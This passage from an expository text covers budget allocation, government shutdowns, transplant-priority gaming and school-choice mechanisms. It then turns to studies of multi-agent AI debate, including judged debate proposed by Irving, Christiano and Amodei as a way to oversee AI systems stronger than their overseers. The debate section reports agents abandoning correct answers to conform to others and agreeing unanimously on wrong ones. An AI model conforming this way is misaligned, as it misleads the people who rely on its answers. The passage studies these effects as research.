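The results moderately supported the theory in upper houses and single-chamber legislatures. But studies that followed the same places over time, or compared places just above and just below a legal cutoff, tended to find that larger legislatures spent less. These methods usually rule out other explanations better than a simple comparison of places does, so the stronger evidence tends to go against the theory.

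The simple model leaves out possible differences between cabinets and legislatures. A minister runs a department and prepares its budget request, while one member of a 200-seat chamber may have no realistic way to get a project into the budget. The model also leaves out the possibility that a larger council keeps a closer watch on officials who waste money.

Even where an extra advocate raises spending, the money may be well spent. *Legislature size and welfare* (2019) studied Brazilian cities whose councils changed size between 2005 and 2008 for reasons unrelated to the cities' circumstances. An additional councillor raised primary school enrollment and lowered infant mortality. In the example's terms, some of these cities had apparently been spending less than 1 on certain needs.

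The extra councillors did not change the quality of education or preventive health care. Voters notice a new school place more easily than a better lesson, and a councillor can more easily take credit for it. A survey of former councillors and an analysis of 346,553 bills also showed a preference for private benefits and local projects. A planner who gives each constituency an advocate should probably expect the same tilt toward benefits the constituency can see.

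### Setting the total before dividing it

The simplest remedy for the common-pool problem is to fix the total first. Suppose a finance minister limits the three departments to a total of 3 units and charges each 1 unit, however the money is divided. A department can then get more only by taking it from the other two. If they split the money equally, their combined net gain is 3, the most they can achieve.

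Even if one department uses persuasion to get all 3 units instead of an equal share, the combined net gain is still about 0.5, compared with a loss of 9 when nobody sets a limit. The limit doesn't have to be exactly right either, since an equal split still produces a gain of about 2.5 if the limit is 6, twice the ideal. A guardian who knows little about what the departments do can therefore prevent most of the damage and leave the division to advocates who know more.

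The economist Jürgen von Hagen and several co-authors have studied two ways for a cabinet to commit itself to a budget total. One is delegation, in which a strong finance minister sets the limits, can refuse requests, and monitors spending during the year. The other is a contract, in which the governing parties negotiate binding targets before the yearly budget round begins. In *Electoral Institutions, Cabinet Negotiations, and Budget Deficits in the European Union*, Hallerberg and von Hagen (1999) found that each method was associated with smaller deficits.

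Which method suits a government depends on how much its members trust one another. Ministers from a single party can usually accept a powerful finance minister, because they want similar things and the prime minister can step in. In a coalition of rivals, the other parties would suspect a finance minister of protecting friends, so they prefer budget targets they have all signed. Britain's Treasury is a standard example of delegation. Since the 1990s, Dutch coalitions have set spending ceilings for their whole term in office.

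*Intra-Cabinet Politics and Fiscal Governance in Times of Austerity* used Irish ministers' speeches in budget debates to estimate how close each minister was to the cabinet's leaders. It found some evidence that ministers close to the finance minister received a larger share of the budget. When the economy worsened, closeness to the prime minister predicted budget shares better. These ministers may have received more because they ran departments that the leaders rightly considered important. But a guardian of the budget who holds down total spending can still favour some departments, which gives anyone who wants more money a reason to get close to the guardian.

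Parliaments can undo the cabinet's work by adding projects afterward. France's constitution prevents this by barring members of parliament from proposing amendments that would increase public spending. Wehner (2010), in *Institutional constraints on profligate politicians*, used data on 57 countries from 1975 to 1998 and found that a parliament divided among more parties was associated with higher deficits only where such limits were missing. Wehner (2006), in *Legislative institutions and fiscal policy*, compared a range of parliamentary rules in 25 countries and found that only the power to amend the budget had a significant effect on spending.

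This may help explain why studies that consider only the number of advocates have conflicting results. Such studies don't distinguish between ten advocates who can each increase total spending and ten who compete for a fixed sum.

Some Swiss cantons have a more automatic restraint. They must raise tax rates if their deficit passes a set threshold, so voters feel the cost of an extra project soon after it starts. Schaltegger and Feld found that these rules did more than spending referendums to weaken the link between cabinet size and spending, though referendums were associated with smaller budgets overall.

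Kontopoulos and Perotti describe the evidence on budget procedures from panels of rich countries as mixed, and note that countries rarely change these procedures. Researchers must therefore compare countries with one another. But a country whose politicians dislike debt may well adopt strict rules and also borrow less, so the lower borrowing may not be due to the rules.

### When the budget is late

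A fixed spending total helps only if someone can set it. In many governments, at least two bodies have to approve the budget, and any of them can refuse.

*Late Budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen, 2012) found that 23% of American state budgets from 1988 to 2007 were approved late. Delays were more frequent and longer when different parties controlled the branches of government, and when a state's finances had changed since the previous year, especially if they had deteriorated. The researchers had predicted these patterns from a model of a war of attrition, the kind of contest that Alesina and Drazen used to explain delays in closing deficits.

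The pattern also makes sense given what each side stands to lose. Last year's budget is an obvious compromise when revenue is stable, but when revenue falls, every proposal leaves somebody worse off than before, and nobody wants to be the first to accept a cut.

In *Overcoming Fiscal Gridlock* (2012), Klarner, Phillips and Muckler found that state politicians were more likely to pass a budget on time when missing the deadline would hurt them personally or politically. How much it hurts them depends largely on what happens by default if no budget passes, which varies a great deal between governments.

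### What the American shutdowns cost

The United States government has one of the harshest defaults. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal agencies from spending money that Congress hasn't approved. If Congress and the president don't agree in time, agencies must send home employees whose salaries depend on annual funding, except those who do certain essential work, such as protecting life and property. These essential employees work without pay until the dispute ends.

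Between October 1 and November 12, 2025, this happened to every agency that depends on annual funding. Two weeks before the shutdown ended, the Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025) estimated the effects of three possible lengths. The actual length matched the middle one.

| Length of shutdown | Federal spending delayed | Reduction in GDP, last quarter of 2025 | GDP never recovered |
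|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $33 billion | $18 billion | $7 billion |
| Six weeks | $54 billion | $28 billion | $11 billion |
| Eight weeks | $74 billion | $39 billion | $14 billion |

Most of the lost activity came back as agencies made their delayed purchases and employees received back pay. The $11 billion that did not come back was mainly work that about 650,000 furloughed employees would have done, and taxpayers still paid for it. Based on the office's GDP figures, the permanent loss is about 0.04% of annual GDP.

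For comparison, Bach (2019), in *35-Day Government Shutdown Cost the U.S. Economy $3 Billion in Permanent Losses*, reported the same office's estimates for the 2018–19 shutdown. It cost $11 billion, $8 billion of which was likely to be recovered. The shutdown was only partial, which probably explains much of the difference.

The Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026) notes that GDP leaves out some of the harm, such as the inconvenience to people who could not get government services. The shutdown also held up $5.3 billion in loans to 10,000 small businesses, according to the federal agency that handles them. Because nobody carried out the household survey in October, the country will never have an official unemployment rate for that month. A deadlock can therefore deprive negotiators of information they need for the next round of bargaining.

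Two more shutdowns followed within months. The first ran from January 31 to February 3, 2026, and affected about half of federal agencies, according to CHDS, an American center for homeland security education. The second affected only the Department of Homeland Security and lasted 76 days. Both arose partly from a dispute over how immigration officers operate, after border agents shot and killed a man named Alex Pretti.

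The longer of the two shows that a default can spare the agencies at the center of a dispute and burden others. The dispute was about immigration enforcement, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that the agencies responsible for it had separate funding and kept working throughout. The burden fell instead on others, including the Coast Guard and airport security staff. More than 90% of the department's employees counted as essential, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Homeland Security Department Shuts Down Amid ICE Raid Impasse* (2026), so the effects on the public were limited at first.

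President Trump also drew on temporary funds to pay many of them. By late April, the White House warned that this money would "soon run out," PBS reported in *Trump signs Homeland Security funding bill, ending record shutdown* (2026). The approaching deadline increased pressure on lawmakers, according to CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown*. On April 30, the House passed a bill that funded most of the department but not immigration enforcement.

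The timing of the settlement fits Alesina and Drazen's point that cushioning the effects of a delay can prolong it, though one case can't prove why the two sides settled when they did. They settled without agreeing on funding for the agencies at the center of the dispute, by removing those agencies from the bill and passing the rest.

### How the default changes the bargaining

Other governments avoid shutdowns by letting the old budget continue. Spain's constitution extends it automatically when no new one passes, so the 2023 budget carried over into 2024 and 2025. This kept schools and hospitals open, but it also meant that nobody had to compromise.

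Continuing last year's budget favors whoever liked last year's priorities, and that side can block any change by doing nothing. A constituency whose needs have grown gets no more than before, and rising prices reduce what everyone's share can buy. At 3% inflation, a budget that stays the same for three years loses more than 8% of its purchasing power.

A harsh default gives both sides a reason to settle quickly, but it can make the settlement less accurate. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed what happens when one side makes a final offer that the other can only accept or reject. Suppose a minister who wants as much money as possible proposes a department's budget to a parliament. Parliament thinks the department should get 100, and considers overspending as bad as underspending by the same amount. If the default is last year's budget of 90, parliament will accept anything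 up to 110. If the default is zero, it will accept anything up to 200, twice what it wanted, because that is no worse than closing the department.

The advantage goes to whoever makes the last offer, and that can also be the legislature. If it passes its own budget at the last minute, it can dare the president to close the government by rejecting it. Wehner's *Assessing the Power of the Purse* includes the default as one of six features in an index of parliaments' power over budgets in 36 countries. If the old budget continues when no new one is approved, a government can carry on without parliament's approval, and parliament has little to bargain with.

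A painful default does not guarantee an agreement either. In 2011, the US Congress gave a special committee a few months to agree on a plan to reduce deficits. If it failed, about $1.2 trillion in automatic cuts would follow, spread over programs that each party wanted to protect. The committee failed anyway, apparently because each side preferred the cuts to the other side's terms, and the cuts began in 2013.

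Congress often moves from one default to the other by passing a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. The current one expires on December 11, 2026. Another lapse would be the third of the year, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The twelve regular spending bills remain unfinished, and Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee responsible for them, said nobody was talking about finishing them yet. Discussion was mostly about how long the next extension should last. The White House had reportedly suggested March 31, and some Democrats wanted February.

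A temporary extension prevents the waste of a shutdown, but it also removes the pressure to finish the actual budget until the next deadline. A shorter extension brings that pressure back sooner but makes crises more frequent. Governments could also choose a default between a shutdown and a full extension, such as last year's budget minus 1% for each month of delay. Everyone would then lose a little by waiting, and no agency would have to close. Programs with the least to spare would still suffer most, so their advocates would probably give in first.

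The same choice arises on the computing cluster, where starting every job automatically by default wasted the budget. If all jobs had waited until the four researchers agreed, no tokens would have been lost, but Rosa would have had far more bargaining power than Nadia, because Rosa's build could wait until Friday and Nadia's launch review could not.

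## Evidence from central allocation: organs and school places

Transplant networks and school districts are closer to the impartial planner described in theory than a budget committee is. A central office applies one published formula to everyone, and nobody bargains over a particular heart or classroom seat. But the office relies on hospitals to report patients' conditions and on parents to report which schools they prefer, and both have a stake in the outcome.

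### How treatment determines a patient's place in line for a heart

The American transplant network gives every adult who needs a heart a status from 1, the most urgent, to 6. When a heart becomes available, the network sorts patients into 68 tiers by status, blood type and distance. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) lists the tiers. Status 1 patients within 500 nautical miles come first, then status 2 patients within 500 and status 3 patients within 250, all of them ahead of a status 1 patient 600 miles away.

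A patient's priority for a heart transplant depends largely on the treatment they are receiving. Sicker patients usually need stronger mechanical support, so treatment is a reasonable sign of urgency. But the doctors who choose the treatment also want their patient to get a heart, which gives them an incentive to choose treatment that raises the patient's priority.

Before October 2018, adult heart allocation had only three tiers, and most patients were in the top one. According to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, the new rule gave more priority to patients on temporary support, such as ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, or a balloon pump, which inflates inside the aorta to help the heart. Stable patients with an LVAD, a long-lasting implanted pump, lost priority. They had been in the second-highest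 tier, and most now start in status 4.

Treatment soon changed in the same direction. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients not on ECMO in the four years before the change with those in a four-year period after it.

| | July 2014 to July 2018 | January 2019 to January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on a balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| Time on the waiting list | 71 days | 19 days |
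| Deaths on the waiting list | 19% | 7% |
| Survival three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

Some doctors probably chose the pump for the priority it brings, and *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of these treatments, mentions the suspicion that provider bias explains the increase. But shorter waits are also a legitimate reason to use more balloon pumps, because the pump is a temporary device and suits a wait of three weeks better than one of ten. Faster transplants may explain the fall in deaths, or the high-urgency group may have come to include healthier patients.

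Patients whose hearts are too stiff, too thick or malformed from birth provide a better test, because these devices generally don't help them. The network had created special exceptions so that they could still move up. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that they tended to reach status 2 by the time of transplant, but apparently through balloon pumps rather than the exceptions. Doctors seem to have chosen the treatment for its effect on the ranking. But the formula may have underrated how sick these patients were, so they didn't necessarily deserve a lower place.

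### Exceptions that take effect before anyone reviews them

A hospital can also request a higher status for a patient, called an exception, by arguing that the patient is as sick as others who qualify for that status. One aim of the 2018 rule was to reduce such requests by adding statuses, but the share of listings with exceptions rose to between 30% and 40%, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026).

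The patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital applies, and a regional board reviews the request afterward. Ahn and colleagues followed 11,508 adults whose hospitals made requests between October 2018 and May 2025. Boards approved 96.9% of requests. Forms took a median of three days to reach the board, and by then 3,007 patients, or 26%, had received a heart.

The boards later turned down 174 of those 3,007. Half of the 86 who got a heart as status 2 patients would otherwise have been in status 4, and more than a quarter in status 6. Ahn and colleagues had full records for 163 of the hearts and estimated that the recipients had passed 11,374 other candidates. That number overstates the harm, because 163 hearts could have gone to only 163 of those people. Within six weeks, 3,898 of the candidates passed over had received another heart, and 163 candidates had died or become too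 sick for a transplant.

Requests that the boards approved are harder to judge. A 97% approval rate could mean that hospitals ask only when they have a good case, or that reviewers rarely say no. If hospitals were exaggerating, patients with exceptions would be less likely to die while waiting, but *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* reports that studies disagree on whether they are. The share of candidates with an exception request ranged from 0% to 100% across hospitals, with a median of about 26%.

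Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests before patients move up. This would stop unjustified transplants but could delay urgent ones. Even under the current system, 124 patients died or became too sick for a transplant while their forms were on the way. Getting the forms to the boards faster would reduce both problems. For children, a national board reviews requests using written guidance. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* found that the board approved nearly every request that followed the guidance, so the guidance is in effect a second formula.

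### What intensive care did for liver patients

In the heart studies, it is hard to separate gaming from good medicine, because nobody knows which treatment each patient would have received if it had no effect on priority. An earlier change in the rules for livers makes the two easier to separate. Until March 2002, a patient in intensive care moved ahead of everyone who wasn't, regardless of how sick either was. The new rule ignored intensive care and ranked patients by MELD, a score calculated from three blood test results. A higher score means a greater risk of death.

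In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, Snyder (2010) compared transplants in the year before the change with those in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker, so medical need alone would have raised the share.

The fall was largest where several transplant centers competed for the same livers.

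| Centers in the area | Share from intensive care, before and after | Average MELD score of those patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13.8% and 10.4% | 29.4 and 30.7 |
| More than one | 26.8% and 14.1% | 26.0 and 31.3 |

Centers that faced competition, then, had been putting healthier patients in intensive care, and they largely stopped when doing so no longer helped those patients get livers. The University of Illinois was the best-known case. According to newspaper reports that Snyder cites, some of its intensive-care patients spent weekends at home, and one was out at dinner when a liver became available. Medicare, the federal health insurance program, fined the university $2 million.

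Snyder found no sign that the gaming had sent livers to the wrong people. If it had, recipients in competitive areas should have become sicker than those elsewhere once the gaming stopped, but they didn't. Apparently each center moved its own sickest patients to the front, so the exaggerations canceled out. As in Emons and Fluet's model of testimony, exaggeration mainly wasted resources, in this case intensive care.

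Exaggerations cancel out only if everyone exaggerates about equally, which seems less likely for hearts because hospitals differ so much in their use of heart exceptions.

The liver reform suggests basing a formula on facts the parties don't control, since a blood test is harder to manipulate than a decision to admit someone to intensive care. Ahn and colleagues describe a new score for heart patients that partly does this. It uses five blood measurements and predicts deaths on the waiting list better than the six statuses do, but it still depends in part on whether a patient is on certain devices. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that designers of new formulas have to consider how people will respond. A formula fitted to old records can go wrong if doctors change their treatments to suit it.

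### How Boston's school formula punished honest families

Parents control the most important input to a school assignment, their own ranking of schools. Until 2005, Boston used a method now known as the Boston mechanism. Each school began by considering only the children who had ranked it first. It admitted them in order of priority, based mainly on whether they had a sibling there or lived within walking distance, with a lottery to break ties. These places were final. Schools with seats left then considered the children who had ranked them second, and so on.

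Suppose three schools, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have one seat each. Mia and Leo both prefer Ash, then Birch, then Cedar. Zoe prefers Birch, then Ash, then Cedar. Leo has the highest priority at Ash, and Mia has the highest at Birch.

If everyone ranks the schools honestly, Leo gets Ash and Zoe gets Birch in the first round. Mia has the best claim to Birch, but it is full before the school considers her, so she ends up at Cedar. If she falsely ranks Birch first, she gets it.

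Deferred acceptance, which Boston adopted instead, makes each place provisional until the end:

1. Mia and Leo apply to Ash, which holds the seat for Leo and rejects Mia. Birch holds its seat for Zoe.
2. Mia applies to Birch. She has a higher priority than Zoe, so Birch takes her and rejects Zoe.
3. Zoe applies to Ash, which keeps Leo.
4. Zoe applies to Cedar and gets in. Nobody is left to reject, so the places become final.

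| Child | Boston, all honest | Boston, Mia lists Birch first | Deferred acceptance, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Cedar | Birch | Birch |
| Leo | Ash | Ash | Ash |
| Zoe | Birch | Cedar | Cedar |

Mia now gets Birch without lying. Listing Ash first doesn't hurt her chances at Birch, because Birch treats her the same whether she lists it first or second. The method is strategy-proof for families as long as they can list as many schools as they like. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each family is assumed to care only about its own child's place.

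Boston's officials asked economists to prove that families were gaming the old system. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, couldn't see what families wanted, so they looked for a choice that is a mistake whatever a family wants. Under the old system, listing a school second was useless if more children listed it first than it had seats. One parents' group warned its members about this and advised them to choose a "safe" second school. Only 45 children listed the Lyndon, a school with 50 seats, as their second choice, while 151 listed it first.

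Many other families didn't know that listing an oversubscribed school second was useless. Of 15,135 students in the 2001–02 school year, 2,910 listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two. About 27% of these students got none of the schools they had listed, compared with 6.5% of all students. The comparison exaggerates the harm, since anyone who wants popular schools is more likely to be disappointed. Only 63 students would certainly have gotten a listed school by dropping their second choice, but this is a minimum because the method can't detect families who lost out in other ways.

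Under the old system, 78% of elementary school applicants received their stated first choice. This made the system look more successful than it was, because the figure included families that had given up on their favorite school and listed a safe one first.

### What happened after the rules changed

Boston's superintendent recommended the new method partly because it "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategize well. England banned the old method for a similar reason, but the results were not what reformers expected.

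Before the ban took effect in 2008, 16 English local authorities used the same method as Boston and 49 already used deferred acceptance. Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2025), in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, compared how school places changed in the two groups. Where the method changed, poorer pupils fell further behind richer pupils in the effectiveness of their schools, measured by how much a school raises its pupils' chances of passing at least five national exams. The gap had been 10.4 percentage points and grew by 0.8 points, or by 1.3 points in areas with more competition for places.

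The likely reason is that richer families had been avoiding the most popular schools because applying was risky. This left places for poorer children whose families applied anyway. When families could safely list their true preferences, the richer ones applied too, and at selective schools their children often did better on the entrance tests. But the ban didn't widen the gap in pupils' own exam results.

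Studies of other cities disagree about which families the old method favors, perhaps because there is no general answer. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, proved that in large school systems, either method can be better for many honest families and many strategic ones. A strategy-proof rule ensures that families don't lose out by being honest, but it doesn't guarantee them better schools.

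Boston gave children within walking distance priority for half of each school's seats and opened the other half to everyone equally. The computer filled the walking-distance seats first. Local children who missed out on those had unusually bad lottery numbers, so they almost never won an open seat. Pathak (2014), in *School Assignment and School Effectiveness*, reports that the result was nearly the same as having no local priority. Boston changed the policy in 2014.

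That year the city also changed which schools each family could list, and ranking schools honestly helps a family less if it can't list the good ones. The Boston Teachers Union later cited a study commissioned by the school district, which found that the new plan had increased inequality.

Some people misreport even when they can't gain from it. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied applicants to graduate psychology programs in Israel, who could rank the same program with and without funding. Applicants often claimed to prefer the place without funding, although the money came with no conditions and the programs couldn't see the rankings. Perhaps they thought asking for money would hurt their chances.

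Districts can also undermine a good rule by limiting how many schools students can list. When Chicago reformed admissions to its nine selective high schools in 2009, it let students list only four, so those with middling scores still had to decide which favorites to leave off.

### Advocates return when the formula is written

Neither of these systems is likely to deadlock over a particular heart or seat. Deferred acceptance always ends, and the 68 tiers produce an order of patients immediately, which matters because a donor heart lasts only hours. The parties argue about the formula instead, with advocates to represent them.

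Federal regulations require about half of the American transplant network's board to be transplant surgeons and physicians, and at least a quarter to be patients, donors and their families. Other members represent transplant hospitals and the organizations that collect organs. Specialist committees, including one for hearts, draft the rules, and anyone may comment before the board votes. Most of these people know which kinds of patient or which part of the country a proposal would help. Snyder notes that the boundaries that kept most livers in the area where they were donated survived partly because areas with plenty of livers didn't want to share them.

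LVAD patients have had to push for higher priority in the same way. By September 2025, the network had approved a rule that moves them to status 3 after six years on the device and status 2 after eight. Patients, advocacy groups and transplant programs liked the idea but objected that the wait for an upgrade was too long, according to *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*.

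In Britain, children waiting for a heart ranked behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and they waited five times as long. After pressure from doctors and families, the health service announced on December 2, 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following week (*NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, The News International, 2026). Some adults will now wait longer, and no medical measurement can settle how to weigh their claims against the children's.

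Families in Boston disagreed about the formula too. A community task force first recommended a different strategy-proof method, called top trading cycles, in which two children can swap their priorities if each prefers the other's school. The superintendent objected that a child's priority at a sibling's school shouldn't be tradable. The leader of the parents' group that had taught its members to strategize opposed any change to the old method.

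These arguments can last a long time, but the old formula stays in use until they are settled. Hearts still go to patients during the debate, so a stalled reform does far less damage than a government shutdown. The delay does benefit whoever the old formula favors, just as extending last year's budget benefits those it favored. Seven years passed between the rule that moved LVAD patients down the list and the approval of one that would eventually move some of them back up.

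## Experiments on whether debate makes AI answers more accurate

Researchers can put the same question to a group of AI agents hundreds of times and change only how the agents communicate, whereas nobody can rerun a real budget round or heart allocation under a different procedure. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, so researchers can measure accuracy directly.

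Researchers use the word "debate" for two designs. In a cooperative debate, agents compare and revise their answers with the shared objective of finding the right one, like a committee of planners. In a judged debate, two agents act as advocates for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them.

### Agents that compare and revise their answers

Most cooperative debates follow a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues published in 2023:

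1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and explanations, with an instruction to use them as advice, and writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

A group of debating agents usually beats a single agent that answers once. But three agents that answer three times each produce nine answers, and a single model also improves if it gets nine tries. In a method called self-consistency, a model answers the question several times independently, and the most common answer is chosen. Comparing debate with self-consistency shows whether the conversation improves accuracy beyond what the extra computation provides.

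Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 small models and 100 questions per task. They chose small models because larger ones already answer most of these questions correctly.

| Task | One answer | Debate, three agents and three rounds | Vote over nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
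| General knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on every task except arithmetic. It did no better than voting on any of the four tasks, and reliably worse on common sense. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange of answers. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stopped rising.

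The comparison favored debate because it matched the two methods on number of answers, not total tokens. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because its agents have to read one another's work.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. Some transcripts grew too long for the models to process, and the agents then returned blank answers, which counted as wrong. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before they corrected this and by less than 0.1 afterward. Long negotiations between agents could fail in the same way.

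Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favorable conclusion about debate. They gave a larger model 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. A vote over ten answers was right 68.7% of the time, and a two-round debate among four agents, at a comparable budget, was right 70.0% of the time. A method in which some copies of the model propose answers and others merge them did best, at 71.4%.

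### Why the studies disagree

In *PACE* (November 2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, including the one by Wunderlich and colleagues, and found that the results depend a lot on the single model's budget. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer and repeated answers had also been tested. The lead disappeared in 53 of these once the single model got several tries. Against repeated answers or a matched budget, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. However, six of the nine studies were skeptical audits of such systems, so this average doesn't show how they perform in general.

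The results that favored multi-agent systems came mostly from particular token budgets and tasks. When models could write only about 100 tokens of reasoning, multi-agent systems scored 7.7 points higher than a single model. With 500 tokens or more, they scored 1.2 to 3.5 points lower. A model that has to stop in the middle of its reasoning probably gains a lot from another turn, regardless of which agent it talks to. Multi-agent systems also did well when they had tools that the single model lacked, and on searches that agents could divide up. They did less well on plans in which each step depends on the last.

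Debate's lead over voting on MMLU-Pro, 13 questions out of 1,000, depends partly on Wunderlich and colleagues' choice to measure the budget by estimated running time. They compared the best version of each method at roughly similar budgets. Debate had more chances to get a high score by luck because it has two settings to adjust, the number of agents and the number of rounds, while voting has only one.

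Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested debate on MMLU-Pro, with a smaller model, five agents and three rounds. Debate was right 56.7% of the time, compared with an estimated 58.1% for voting at the same number of tokens. The margin of error runs from debate being 6.5 points behind to 3.5 points ahead, so the result is also consistent with a 1.3-point lead for debate. The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. When all the agents see the same question, debate and voting are about equally accurate, and small differences in the model, the team and the measure of cost can put either one ahead.

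Debate uses many more tokens as the group grows. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the others' latest answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula implies that they use as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. If r is 0.75, three agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 18 independent answers, and ten agents use as many as 165. The debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran used more tokens than the formula implies because the transcripts kept growing.

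### When each agent knows something different

If every agent has the same material, debate can't add information and is only another way to use computation. It should help more when the agents know different things, as they did on the computing cluster, where only Nadia's agent had her projections.

To test whether debate makes AI answers more accurate, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents a puzzle in which they had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favored the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of those.

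| Procedure | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Five agents vote without talking | 7.7% |
| Five agents debate | 18.2% |
| Random choice | 25% |
| One agent sees all ten criteria | 92.5% |

Debate was more accurate than voting but less accurate than chance. The agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the puzzles. Replacing their messages with messages about other puzzles raised accuracy to 24.8%, so even the gain over voting may not have come from what the agents told one another. The debate used about 23,600 tokens, compared with 777 for the single agent with all the evidence. A second model, tested on 50 puzzles, chose correctly on all of them when one agent had all the evidence and on none when the evidence was split.

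These were small models, and stronger ones may share evidence better. Still, the gap between 18% and 92% is a strong argument for putting all the facts in one place before anyone decides, as a planner naturally does. However, unlike parties competing for a budget, these agents had no reason to hide anything.

### Giving up the right answer to agree with others

Debate can also make a group less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. They used three models of different ability, alone and in combination. On common-sense questions, all ten teams did worse after debating. On general knowledge, results were mixed, but some losses were large.

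| Team | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the strongest model | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| One strongest, two weakest | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| Two middle, one weakest | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| One middle, two weakest | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| One of each | 57.8% | 63.4% |

More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else had given it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reliably reduce the switches from right to wrong and in many cases increased them.

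Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents corrected a wrong answer more often (7.6% of cases) than they abandoned a right one (4.0%). This may be partly because most of the models they used were newer.

The effect of debate also depends on the difficulty of the questions, because the same agents can gain accuracy on hard questions and lose it on easy ones. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. On a hard question that half of the agents get right at first, 10% of the group improves and 5% gets worse. On an easier question that 80% get right at first, only 4% improves and 8% gets worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the general rule that a round of debate lowers accuracy if the share of right answers is already above i/(i + h), where i is the chance of a helpful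 switch and h the chance of a harmful one. In this example, the threshold is two-thirds.

Debating agents tend to conform to one another, so their agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, debating agents unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) had agents infer product features, such as a shoe's heel height, from pictures and titles. One or two rounds of debate improved the answers, but after that the agents often agreed on a wrong one.

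### Advocates before a judge

Judged debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two copies of such a system argue before a person, because each copy would expose the other's mistakes. The idea resembles the economic theory of rival advocates, with a weaker model or a layperson as the judge.

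Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used this procedure:

1. The judge sees a true statement and a false one, chooses between them, and reports how confident the choice is.
2. Two copies of a strong model each receive one of the statements to defend.
3. Both write up to 100 words at the same time, then read each other's argument and respond, for three turns each.
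4. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses again.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, often assigned at random, and the judge may be able to question the model.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. After a debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could quote the story, so part of this gain came from giving judges evidence they lacked.

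*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

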